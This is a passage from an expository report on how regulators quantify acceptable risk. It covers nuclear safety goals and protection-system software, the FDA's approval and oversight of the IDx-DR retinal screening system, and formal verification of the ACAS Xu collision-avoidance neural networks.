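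The NRC set two numerical objectives. For people near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents, and the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of their cancer risk from all other causes. Gordon and colleagues give the usual values as 5 × 10^-7 per year for prompt death within a mile and 2 × 10^-6 per year for fatal cancer within ten miles.

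Checking these objectives directly requires a Level 3 assessment, so NRC staff use two surrogates that are easier to calculate. One is a core-damage frequency of 10^-4 per reactor-year. The other is a frequency of 10^-5 for a large early release, meaning one that escapes before people nearby have had time to leave. If such a release happens at that rate and kills an average close neighbour one time in 20, the neighbour's yearly risk is

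10^-5 × 0.05 = 5 × 10^-7,

which just meets the objective for prompt death.

The NRC had first proposed a different limit, one large release of any kind per million reactor-years, without defining "large". Its staff worked on a definition until 1993. They concluded that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was meant to represent, and the Commission told them to stop.

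None of these figures is a licensing requirement, because the Commission decided in 1990 that the calculations were too uncertain for that. It presumes that a plant that complies with its regulations is adequately safe, and uses the goals to judge whether the regulations are strict enough. It also works with mean estimates, and its staff have used the goals without stating confidence levels, as NRC (1997) acknowledged. A core-damage frequency of 10^-4 in a US assessment is therefore an estimate, not a bound that holds with 95% confidence.

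The goals also cover only death and illness. NRC staff pointed out in 1997 that contaminated land had been a major consequence of the Chernobyl accident, but the Commission never adopted a goal for land contamination. The Fukushima accident forced more than 100,000 people from their homes, but its radiation killed very few people, if any. A plant could meet both health objectives and still have accidents like that more often than the public would accept.

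### Tolerable risk in Britain

The British scheme grew out of the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a power station on the Suffolk coast. In his 1986 report, the inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, asked the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) to publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). According to the European ALARA Network's *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, this document responded to the need to move beyond treating things as either safe or unsafe.

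HSE divided risk into three bands. An intolerable risk is one that no ordinary benefit can justify. A broadly acceptable risk is so low that regulators would not usually press for improvements. Risks between the two are tolerable only if the operator has reduced them to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

The regulator now draws the lines for a member of the public at a yearly risk of death of one in 10,000 and one in a million. For an accident that kills 100 people, the lines are one in 100,000 and one in 10 million per year. In its 1992 revision, HSE also asked that new stations keep the risk to any member of the public below one in 100,000, according to The Independent's *Nuclear disaster 'is million-to-one chance'*.

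The ALARP duty comes from a 1974 law under which employers must ensure safety "so far as is reasonably practicable". In practice, an operator has had to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose a modification lowers the frequency of a £10 billion accident by one in 100,000 per year for 40 years. Its expected benefit is £4 million. If "grossly" means a factor of three, the operator must make the change at any cost up to £12 million. This limit is only as accurate as the estimated reduction in frequency. If the modification actually prevents ten times as many accidents, its expected benefit is £40 million.

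This test is now in dispute. A taskforce commissioned by the prime minister recommended replacing gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate to the risk. Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* quotes a judge who called the stricter test "an unjustified gloss" on the law. In February 2026 the government issued nine principles for applying ALARP. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear safety regulator, welcomed them in *Government, regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026).

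ONR has also proposed renaming the lower lines from Basic Safety Objectives to Regulatory Focus Levels. Under the draft that ONR (2026) released for consultation in July, inspectors should not ask for further safety improvements once a plant meets these levels, even if they are technically possible. Some levels would become less strict. For a person living near a plant in normal operation, the level would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts of radiation a year. The levels are not targets for operators, whose legal duty to reduce risk continues after a plant meets them.

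The taskforce also wanted the government to define tolerable risk for nuclear power, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules*. ONR is waiting for a government expert panel to report on the subject and intends to publish its final principles by the end of 2026. This makes the choice of acceptable risk an open political decision, as Littlewood and Strigini recommended for aircraft software.

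### Comparing the calculations with the accident record

The world has about 440 power reactors. If each has a core-damage frequency of 10^-4 per year, the expected number of damaged cores is

440 × 10^-4 = 0.044 per year,

or one every 23 years. At 10^-5, the benchmark that many countries use, it would be one every 227 years. National standards differ by a factor of 100. The United States has an objective of 10^-4 and the Netherlands a limit of 10^-6, while Germany sets no number.

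Commercial reactors have operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. The major accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged five cores, three of them at Fukushima. That is 1.5 accidents, or 2.5 damaged cores, per 10,000 reactor-years. If the true rate were 10^-4 accidents per reactor-year, the expected number by now would be two, and the chance of three or more would be about 32%. At 10^-5, that chance would be about one in 900. The record is therefore compatible with the US benchmark of 10^-4, but not with the claim that past reactors averaged 10^-5.

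Critics of risk assessment see this as evidence that the calculations are too optimistic, since designers often claim 10^-5 or less. They attribute the gap to events that analysts leave out or underrate, such as operators disabling safety systems at Chernobyl or a tsunami higher than the sea wall. In 1987, the NRC's advisory committee listed "inevitable incompleteness" among the method's limitations. Some critics also count partial meltdowns in early and experimental reactors, which raises the observed rate.

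Defenders reply that the record combines very different reactors. Chernobyl's reactor was unstable at low power and lacked Western-style containment, and operators elsewhere improved their plants after each accident. A low figure for a modern plant therefore need not match the average of the past 60 years. This is a fair point, but it makes the low figure almost impossible to check. By the 3/p rule, supporting a figure of 10^-5 per reactor-year would take 300,000 reactor-years without core damage, or about 680 years of operation by the present world fleet. Fixing the causes of past accidents also does not show that analysts have identified the causes of future ones.

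Analysts have traditionally assessed each reactor on its own, but at Fukushima one tsunami led to the meltdown of three. Many regulators are now looking for ways to set safety goals for a whole site, including its stores of used fuel.

### The software that shuts the reactor down

A protection system monitors quantities such as temperature and pressure and shuts the reactor down if they leave the safe range. It may go months without being needed, so engineers state its reliability as a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails when it is needed. If a plant needs an emergency shutdown once a year and a failed shutdown leads to an accident, a failure probability of 10^-7 per demand means one such accident every 10 million years on average.

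According to Littlewood and Strigini, the requirement for the protection system of Sizewell B was 10^-7, and for the proposed UK EPR, a French-designed reactor, it was 10^-9. They found it discouraging that the requirement had become a hundred times stricter without matching progress in ways to show that a system meets it. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results* explains that the EPR's designers set their overall risk objectives at the broadly acceptable level, not merely inside the tolerable band.

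If one computer can simulate a demand every minute, the 3/p rule gives the following testing times at 95% confidence.

| Failure probability per demand | Failure-free demands needed | Time on one computer |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-4 | 30,000 | 3 weeks |
| 10^-7 | 30 million | 57 years |
| 10^-9 | 3 billion | 5,700 years |

Engineers therefore split the claim between diverse channels, meaning separate systems of different design, any one of which can shut the reactor down. Sizewell B has a computerised primary system and a secondary system that uses no software. The figure usually quoted for the software alone is about 10^-4, which is within reach of testing. The secondary system then has to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000, and the two must fail independently:

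10^-4 × 10^-3 = 10^-7.

The reliability an engineer can claim for software depends on the system and the evidence. A protection system, for example, can in principle consist of a few lines of code with no operating system. Some engineers cite Littlewood and Strigini for a general limit of 10^-4 or 10^-5, but the two deny having set one.

Canada's criteria rely less on multiplying the failure probabilities of separate systems. Each safety system must fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000. Canadian reactors generally have two separate shutdown systems. If these failed independently, both would fail on fewer than one demand in a million. The criterion for failing to shut down at all is one in 100,000, ten times higher, to allow for causes of failure that the systems share.

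### Why separately written programs fail together

The exact formula for two channels is

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails | A fails).

Using the Sizewell figures, suppose the secondary system fails on one in ten of the demands on which the software fails, instead of one in 1,000. The combined failure probability rises from 10^-7 to 10^-5, although each system alone is as reliable as before.

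Hardware engineers can reduce shared causes of failure by giving each channel its own power supply and its own room. Programs are harder to separate, because different people make similar mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide whether radar signals showed an incoming missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million inputs.

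Most of the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if the programs had failed independently. Some students had made different mistakes that made their programs fail on the same unusual inputs.

Simple arithmetic shows how this happens. Suppose 1% of demands are difficult, and a typical program fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each program fails on one demand in 1,000. Two programs written separately will both fail on

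0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10^-4

of demands, which is a hundred times the 10^-6 that multiplying their overall failure rates would give.

The experiment showed that engineers cannot assume different programs will fail independently. Its factor of ten does not carry over to reactors, because it used students and a single problem. Diversity may still be useful, since two different programs may fail together far less often than two copies of one.

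In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) calculated how much a system's estimated failure rate depends on the assumption that its programs fail independently. In their example, three programs vote on every output once a second, and each is wrong one time in a million. If the programs fail independently, the system's probability of failure is about 10^-8 per hour. Without independence, it could be anywhere from 0 to about 10^-2. As they argued for aircraft, no practical test could narrow that range.

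### A channel simple enough to be perfect

Bev Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby found a way around part of this problem. They consider a complex channel A, whose failure probability testers can measure, and a channel B so simple that it may contain no faults at all. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails on a demand) × P(B is imperfect).

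The two probabilities can be multiplied because the second is the chance that B has a fault, not the rate at which B fails. Whether B has a fault is fixed once its engineers finish it, and does not depend on how difficult a particular demand is. If A fails on one demand in 10,000 and there is one chance in 1,000 that B has a fault, the probability that both fail on a demand is at most 10^-7, the Sizewell figure.

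The engineers still need grounds for the one-in-1,000 figure. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, defines a perfect program as one that will never fail in a specific operating environment. Sufficiently simple software may be perfect, but this is never certain. Zhao uses conservative assumptions to derive probabilities of perfection from failure-free tests, the quality of the development process and formal proofs. Some results are so conservative that they support only weak claims.

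The argument also assumes that doubts about A are unrelated to doubts about B. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the engineers gave both channels the same wrong shutdown limit, and suppose this mistake would make both fail on one demand in 100. That alone adds 10^-5 to the probability that both channels fail on a demand, which is a hundred times the Sizewell figure. Reaching the EPR's 10^-9 with the same channel A would require the chance that B is imperfect to be below one in 100,000, and few arguments of any kind, including those about software, justify that much confidence.

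### Learned components in nuclear safety

In Britain, an operator needs a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the plant is safe at each stage of its life. Under draft guidance in ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), an operator that uses AI to help write a safety case should check that the AI-generated material suits its purpose and tell readers where AI substantially influenced the content or analysis. ONR also used AI, under human oversight, to draft the new principles. ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) describes funded AI pilots in a secure test environment to assess regulatory benefits and risks.

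Using AI to write about a protection system is very different from putting a neural network inside one. The July consultation replaces the term "computer-based safety systems" with "programmable safety systems". ONR explains the change by citing software and programmable chips, and doesn't mention learned components. The general principles would still apply to a neural network. They call for stronger justification where the hazard is greater and more caution where there is more uncertainty.

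Littlewood and Rushby's argument suggests that a network could serve as channel A, because 30,000 realistic demands without a failure would support a claimed failure probability of 10^-4 per demand, as it would for any other program. A network would make a poor channel B, because nobody can read its weights and conclude that it has no faults, unless it had so few possible inputs that engineers could check every one, as with the controller of the gas tank's relief valve.

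## Medical devices: a learned diagnostic system approved with a known error rate

Medical device regulators have no common numerical target like those that aviation and nuclear regulators use for rare disasters. They judge whether a device's benefits justify its remaining risks. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised on that basis a learned system that misses about one in eight cases of the disease it is designed to detect.

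### How much risk a device may carry

Device makers manage risk under the international standard ISO 14971. A manufacturer identifies the ways its device could cause harm, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, reduces the risks, and monitors them after the device goes on sale. The standard requires criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels, according to the reference site DocMCP. Senior managers set the policy behind the criteria, guided by regulations and other standards, according to RAPS's *Newly revised ISO standard*. Two manufacturers could therefore follow ISO 14971 correctly and accept different risks from similar products.

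The manufacturer must then weigh residual risk against benefit. According to MedDeviceGuide, an online guide for manufacturers, it does this for any single risk that is still unacceptable after all measures have been taken, for the device as a whole before release, and continually once patients are using it.

US and EU rules differ on when a manufacturer may stop reducing risk. ISO 14971 lets a manufacturer aim for risks as low as reasonably practicable, as in British nuclear regulation, or as low as reasonably achievable. StarFish Medical's *Medical Device Risk Management* quotes a third option, reducing risk as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires the third. According to NAMSA's *Risk Management for MDR*, this applies even to negligible risks, which ISO 14971 lets a manufacturer disregard. The FDA recognises ISO 14971,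 but its legal test is a "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, which does not separately require manufacturers to reduce every risk as far as possible.

Even the European rule can't require a diagnostic program to catch every case. A program that referred every patient to a specialist would never miss one, but it would be useless for screening. At some point, catching one more case isn't worth the extra false referrals, and neither set of rules gives a figure for that point.

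### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness, and treatment works best early. The program IDx-DR checks for it in photographs of the retina taken at a primary care office. Separate detectors, most of them neural networks, search for particular signs such as bleeding, and another learned algorithm combines their outputs. No doctor reviews the images. The American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018) reported that the program gives one of two instructions: refer the patient to an eye specialist, or screen again in 12 months.

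The FDA based its decision on a trial that Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues described in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018). In 2017, ten US primary care practices enrolled 900 people aged 22 or over who had diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Staff who had never photographed an eye received four hours of training, then took two pictures of each eye. The system's maker, IDx, paid for the study, but an outside company held the locked program and kept IDx away from it until the data were final.

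The trial also needed a trustworthy diagnosis for each patient. Expert photographers took stereoscopic pictures covering more than twice as much of the retina as the program's images, and scans that measured its thickness. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the program's results. They counted a patient as having the disease if either eye had more than mild retinopathy or a related swelling near the centre of the retina.

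Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the program refers, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the program clears. The investigators set the thresholds for both in advance, with input from the FDA.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Level the trial had to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |
| Target | 85% | 82.5% |
| Correct results | 173 of 198 | 556 of 621 |
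| Estimate | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 81.8% to 91.2% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

Partway through the study, the investigators began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases. The specificity estimate corrects for this, so it differs slightly from 556 out of 621.

Abràmoff and colleagues report that the program exceeded its targets, and both estimates did. But the interval for sensitivity extends below the 85% target, so the trial can't exclude a true value somewhat under it. The trial did comfortably rule out a sensitivity of 75% or less.

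These results come from the 819 participants with both a usable program result and a reference grading. The program rejected the images of 33 others as too poor, and ten of these people had the disease. Counting the ten as misses would lower the observed sensitivity from 87.4% to 83.2%. Another 40 had no completed grading. If the program had been wrong about every one of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, which would still have passed the test.

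### From percentages to patients

Among the 500 analysed participants who joined through ordinary recruitment, 97 had the disease, or 19.4%. At a prevalence of 20%, a group of 1,000 patients contains 200 with the disease and 800 without it, so the expected errors are

missed cases = 200 × (1 − 0.872) ≈ 26

false referrals = 800 × (1 − 0.907) ≈ 74.

The confidence intervals correspond to 18 to 36 missed cases and 58 to 94 false referrals. At the performance levels the trial had to rule out, the program would have missed 50 cases and made 180 false referrals.

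Prevalence changes these numbers even if the program performs exactly as before.

| Prevalence | Missed per 1,000 | False referrals per 1,000 | Share of "no disease" results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 84 | 1.5% |
| 20% | 26 | 74 | 3.4% |
| 30% | 38 | 65 | 5.7% |

The same device therefore gives more false reassurance in a clinic with sicker patients. The table also uses the same sensitivity for every clinic, which is optimistic because advanced disease is easier to detect than early disease and clinics see them in different proportions.

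### What the error rate promises

The trial supports a guarantee that if a person with the disease comes in for screening, the program will miss it with probability at most 18.2%. The confidence level is 97.5% because the guarantee uses only one end of a 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side. The random element is which patient arrives. The guarantee holds only for that version of the program, used with adequate images from the same type of camera, on people like those in the trial.

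The FDA promised less in its 2018 order, finding that a set of special controls gave reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. One of these controls, according to the decision summary reproduced in Innolitics' *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR*, concerns a description of the patients and clinical setting in the maker's tests of the device.

An error rate of one in eight would be unacceptable for a flight-control computer, but it is tolerable here because each error does limited harm. A patient referred by mistake has an unnecessary eye examination, and the specialist can correct the result before any treatment. A missed patient should return within a year, and most of the missed cases were not urgent. The program referred 37 of the 38 participants whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, and 47 of 51 when thickness scans were also counted.

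This limit on harm depends on the patient coming back. Abràmoff and colleagues note that fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. Someone who takes a clear result as permission to stay away for several years loses most of the protection. Even if a patient returns on time, the same program may miss the disease again because the eye will have changed little.

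None of this guarantees anything to an individual patient. Suppose the program never detects one form of the disease, which accounts for one case in ten, and detects 97% of the other cases. Its average sensitivity would be about 87%, as in the trial, but a patient with the undetected form would get a wrong answer every time.

The investigators found no significant effect of age, sex or race on sensitivity, but this is weak evidence for small groups. Only 12 of the 819 analysed participants were Asian, and few of them can have had the disease, so even a large difference could have gone unnoticed. The program did raise fewer false alarms in people over 65. Abràmoff and colleagues think it sometimes mistakes a reflective membrane, common in younger eyes, for a sign of disease. A young patient with such a membrane might receive the same false alarm year after year.

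A clear result also doesn't rule out other diseases. The program failed to flag six of the eleven participants with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. These six cases don't count as errors because the specification didn't include glaucoma.

### Performance outside the trial

An almost identical version of the program had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. In the clinics, the share of missed cases was about four times as high. Part of this increase came from distribution shift, since novices took the photographs and the patients had not been selected for a dataset. Another part came from a stricter reference standard. Experts in the laboratory study graded the same pictures that the program analyzed, while the Wisconsin readers could find disease outside the program's field of view.

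According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics use the system, and it takes on contractual liability in place of the clinicians. Some of the largest tests of such programs in routine care were of a competitor, EyeArt. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, a 2026 article that reviews the field, cites a sensitivity of 95.7% for EyeArt over 30,405 consecutive episodes in England's national screening programme. That suggests a learned system can perform well at scale, but it doesn't show that IDx-DR does, or that EyeArt is better, because the patients and the definition of disease differed.

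The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, has tested changes to its system in two ways. For a new software version in 2022, it ran the program on the images from the original trial. The FDA record reproduced by Innolitics (2022) gives a sensitivity of 87.69% and a specificity of 90.07%. Reusing the images allows a direct comparison between versions, but it cannot show whether clinics' patients or photographs have changed since 2017. For a successor with a cheaper handheld camera, the company recruited new patients at eight practices in 2023. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* explains that this camera takes one picture per eye, with less contrast and a smaller view of the retina. The old images could not have shown how well the program works on such pictures.

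### Models that change after approval

If every retraining required a new application, manufacturers might leave known weaknesses in place. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve certain changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), finalized that August, applies such plans to AI.

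A plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. The manufacturer may make those changes without asking the FDA again if each new version passes the agreed tests. Possible changes include retraining on new data or accepting images from another model of camera. The December 2024 version of the guidance, as transcribed in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), also covered models that update automatically. According to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025), a change that falls outside the plan or fails its criteria needs a new submission.

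In a January 2025 presentation, the FDA gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers during a procedure. The system's plan allows the maker to speed up detection if sensitivity and specificity stay above a preset level. The maker can immediately release a retrained version that is 20% faster and just as accurate, but not a version for a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan doesn't include dose changes.

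With such a plan, the FDA approves a test rather than a particular set of weights. If the test allowed each update to be up to one percentage point less sensitive than the previous version, sensitivity could fall from 87% to 77% over ten updates, with every version passing. A fixed minimum, as in the FDA's example, prevents this. The test data also have to stay hidden from the developers, or successive versions will gradually adapt to them.

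### Devices that generate text

Generative AI, which produces text or images in response to open-ended requests, is harder to fit into this scheme. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that by September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. The agency does let some companies collect data from real use before authorisation, through a pilot programme. One participant makes a voice agent that provides therapy by telephone.

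On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The paper states that it is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. It suggests judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Before approval, a device would undergo standard tests of safety and clinical skill, somewhat as doctors sit examinations, and then have to be shown to work under realistic clinical conditions.

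A long medical conversation is hard to evaluate partly because the possible inputs are so numerous, and partly because it has no answer key. IDx-DR could also receive an enormous variety of photographs, but a sample of patients was enough to estimate its average error rate. It had only two possible verdicts, and the Wisconsin readers could mark each one right or wrong. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), a regulatory specialist complains that the FDA paper doesn't discuss how developers should write the requirements that would determine pass marks. That objection seems correct, and better benchmarks alone would not resolve it.

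The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz says the agency has allowed for this trade in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make it. Monitoring works best for frequent errors. If clinicians review 300 randomly chosen conversations a month, then in the first month they have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 100 conversations. For an error that occurs once in 10,000, they would need more than eight years to have the same chance, and patients would be at risk in the meantime.

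### Better than present care

According to the law firm WSGR, the FDA is also asking whether to compare a device with the care patients would probably receive without it, which may be a delayed appointment or nothing at all. The argument for IDx-DR already depended on this comparison. An FDA official quoted in Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy* said that about half of patients with diabetes did not see their eye doctor every year. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases.

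If half of the 200 people with the disease in the earlier group of 1,000 patients have an examination, the highest of those figures, doctors find 73 of them. If IDx-DR screens all 1,000 at their ordinary clinic, it refers 174 of the 200. A program with frequent errors can thus find more than twice as many cases as present care because it reaches more people. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a randomised trial that supports the claim of wider reach, in which an autonomous system raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%.

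A referral only helps a patient who acts on it, however. Let a be the share of patients who have an eye examination now, h the sensitivity of that examination, s the program's sensitivity and f the share of referred patients who go on to see a specialist. If everyone is screened, the program leads to more diagnoses when

s × f > a × h.

With the figures above, f must exceed 0.5 × 0.73 / 0.872, or about 42%. If 90% of patients already attended examinations that found 90% of cases, f would have to exceed about 93%. The argument for the same program can therefore succeed in a poorly served district and fail in a well-served one.

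The case for approving a diagnostic system can fail even when the system improves results overall. Some patients who would have had a careful examination will receive a false all-clear instead, and the gains to others don't compensate them. Errors may also become correlated, because a faulty software update could affect every clinic that uses the system.

The evidence for the comparison is also indirect. The trial had no group receiving ordinary care and did not measure whether patients kept their sight. The figures for ophthalmologists come from separate studies of other patients. Comparison with no examination would also justify a much worse program than this one. A clinic that has already bought the camera could send its photographs to human readers elsewhere, a method researchers had studied widely before IDx-DR existed. If that service is available and affordable, the program has to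 improve on it too.

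## Neural networks proved or certified within a bounded set of inputs

The IDx-DR trial could only estimate how often a learned system makes mistakes. For some smaller neural networks, engineers can prove that a particular mistake never happens within a given range of inputs. The guarantee is deterministic, so it doesn't depend on how often each input occurs. Researchers developed many of the proof methods on a set of networks designed to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft.

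### Collision advice from 45 small networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn. Its developers computed the best advice for millions of situations in advance and stored it in a table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the table needs more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained neural networks that imitate the table and need less than 3 megabytes.

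The advisory depends on seven quantities: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction θ, its heading ψ relative to the aircraft's own, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous advisory. The researchers allowed nine values for the time and five for the previous advisory, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs, passes them through 300 units in six layers, and scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn is necessary) and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

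Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But the networks accept any distance or angle within a range, so even that many tests leave some inputs untested.

One property that Katz and colleagues checked is that if an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network never advises "clear of conflict". In symbols, for every input with

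1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

the network must satisfy

score(clear of conflict) > lowest of the other four scores.

Distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. Katz and colleagues proved the property for 42 networks, leaving out the three that apply when the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay separated in height for at least another minute.

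### How Reluplex searches for a violation

Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, searches the stated region for an input that produces the forbidden output. Such an input is a counterexample to the property, and showing that none exists proves the property. A verifier is *complete* if, given enough time, it always either finds a counterexample or proves the property.

The difficulty comes from the units, each of which computes a weighted sum z of the previous layer's values and outputs max(0, z). A unit is "on" if z is positive, so that it outputs z, and "off" if z is negative, so that it outputs 0. If we knew which units were on, the whole network would reduce to linear equations, which standard methods solve quickly. But 300 units have 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations of on and off. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method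 is fast in every case.

A made-up network with two units shows how the search works. Its input x lies between 0 and 1, and it computes

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, 2x − 1)

y = a − b.

Suppose an engineer claims that y never exceeds 0.6. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so a quick estimate gives an upper bound on y of 1 − 0 = 1. That bound is too loose to settle the claim because it combines the largest a with the smallest b, and no single x produces both.

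The verifier assumes that y > 0.6 and checks each case. Unit a needs no split, because x is never negative. Unit b can be off or on.

- If b is off, then x ≤ 0.5 and y = x, so y is at most 0.5.
- If b is on, then x ≥ 0.5 and y = x − (2x − 1) = 1 − x, so y is again at most 0.5.

Neither case allows y > 0.6, so the claim holds for all infinitely many values of x. If the engineer had claimed that y never exceeds 0.4, the first case would have given a counterexample, x = 0.45, which anyone can check by running the network.

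Reluplex avoids splitting for as long as possible. It treats the sum entering a unit and the unit's output as separate variables, temporarily allows values that break the unit's input-output rule, and repairs one violation at a time. To refute the claim that y stays below 0.4, it could start by setting y to 0.45, a to 0.45 and b to 0, and then set x to 0.45 to match a. The sum entering unit b is now 2 × 0.45 − 1 = −0.1, for which the unit outputs 0. All the values are now consistent, so x = 0.45 is a counterexample, found without splitting.

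After trying to repair the same unit five times, Reluplex splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case. It also keeps narrowing the range of each variable's possible values, which often shows that a unit must be on or off. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the units settled all the others. The 42 proofs about the approaching intruder took 52,080 splits, an average of 1,240 per network.

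### From days to two minutes

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. The table gives five of them, with running times from 2017.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41; 4 unfinished | 110 hours |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
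| Intruder far away: always "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| Large separation in height: never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | Not given |
| Large separation in height after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The counterexample exposed a real discrepancy between the network and the original table. Simulations had also shown this discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to correct it.

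Verifiers have become much faster since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an annual contest that started in 2020. The contest includes the same ten properties, with the first four applied to all 45 networks, for a total of 186 problems. Three programs solved all 186 within the time limit of 116 seconds per problem, finding 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The solved problems include the property about strong turns that Reluplex could not finish.

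Some of the speed comes from graphics processors, and some from better bounds. The leading programs pass upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer, as in the quick estimate for the two-unit network, but they express the bounds as linear functions of the inputs, which keeps track of how a and b vary together. They split a unit, or the range of an input, only where the bounds are still too loose. A deliberately simple program in the contest, which computed such bounds but never split, proved only 54 of the 139 true properties.

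The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Seven programs solved all 62 problems about Collins Aerospace networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last. These networks have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters, while each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000.

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on how many inputs can vary as well as how many parameters it has. One benchmark contains networks with up to 68 million parameters that generate pictures of a vehicle at a requested distance, but only five inputs vary. The two best programs solved 20 of its 21 problems. In a classifier for even a small colour picture, thousands of pixel values can vary at once.

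Image classifiers remain hard to verify even when their developers train them to be easy to verify. For one benchmark, a researcher ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems about six such classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It left 2,994 unsolved, including 14% of the problems for one classifier. Training the classifiers to be robust also makes them less accurate. One of them labels 84% of small test pictures correctly. For 66% of the pictures, α,β-CROWN proved that the label stays correct when every pixel value changes by up to 2/255 of its range. A classifier of the same design, trained to withstand changes of 8/255, labels 57% of unaltered pictures correctly, and the proof succeeds for 35%.

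### The property may leave out what matters

A proof covers only what the property states. In the property about the approaching intruder, the two aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet away they meet in less than a second if they are at the same height. In that time, a strong turn of 3 degrees per second would move an aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet. The proof rules out absurd advice, but doesn't show that the network warns the aircraft early enough to avoid a collision.

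A property can also be too strict. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check whether "clear of conflict" could ever receive the worst of the five scores when the intruder was distant and slow. It could in 35 of the 36 networks they tested. They later decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice.

For images, the property usually verified is that small changes to the pixels do not change the label. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) noted that most work on verifying neural networks had concentrated on this property. In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) objected that pixel noise can represent sensor errors but not the changes in brightness, saturation or scale that an aircraft's camera will encounter.

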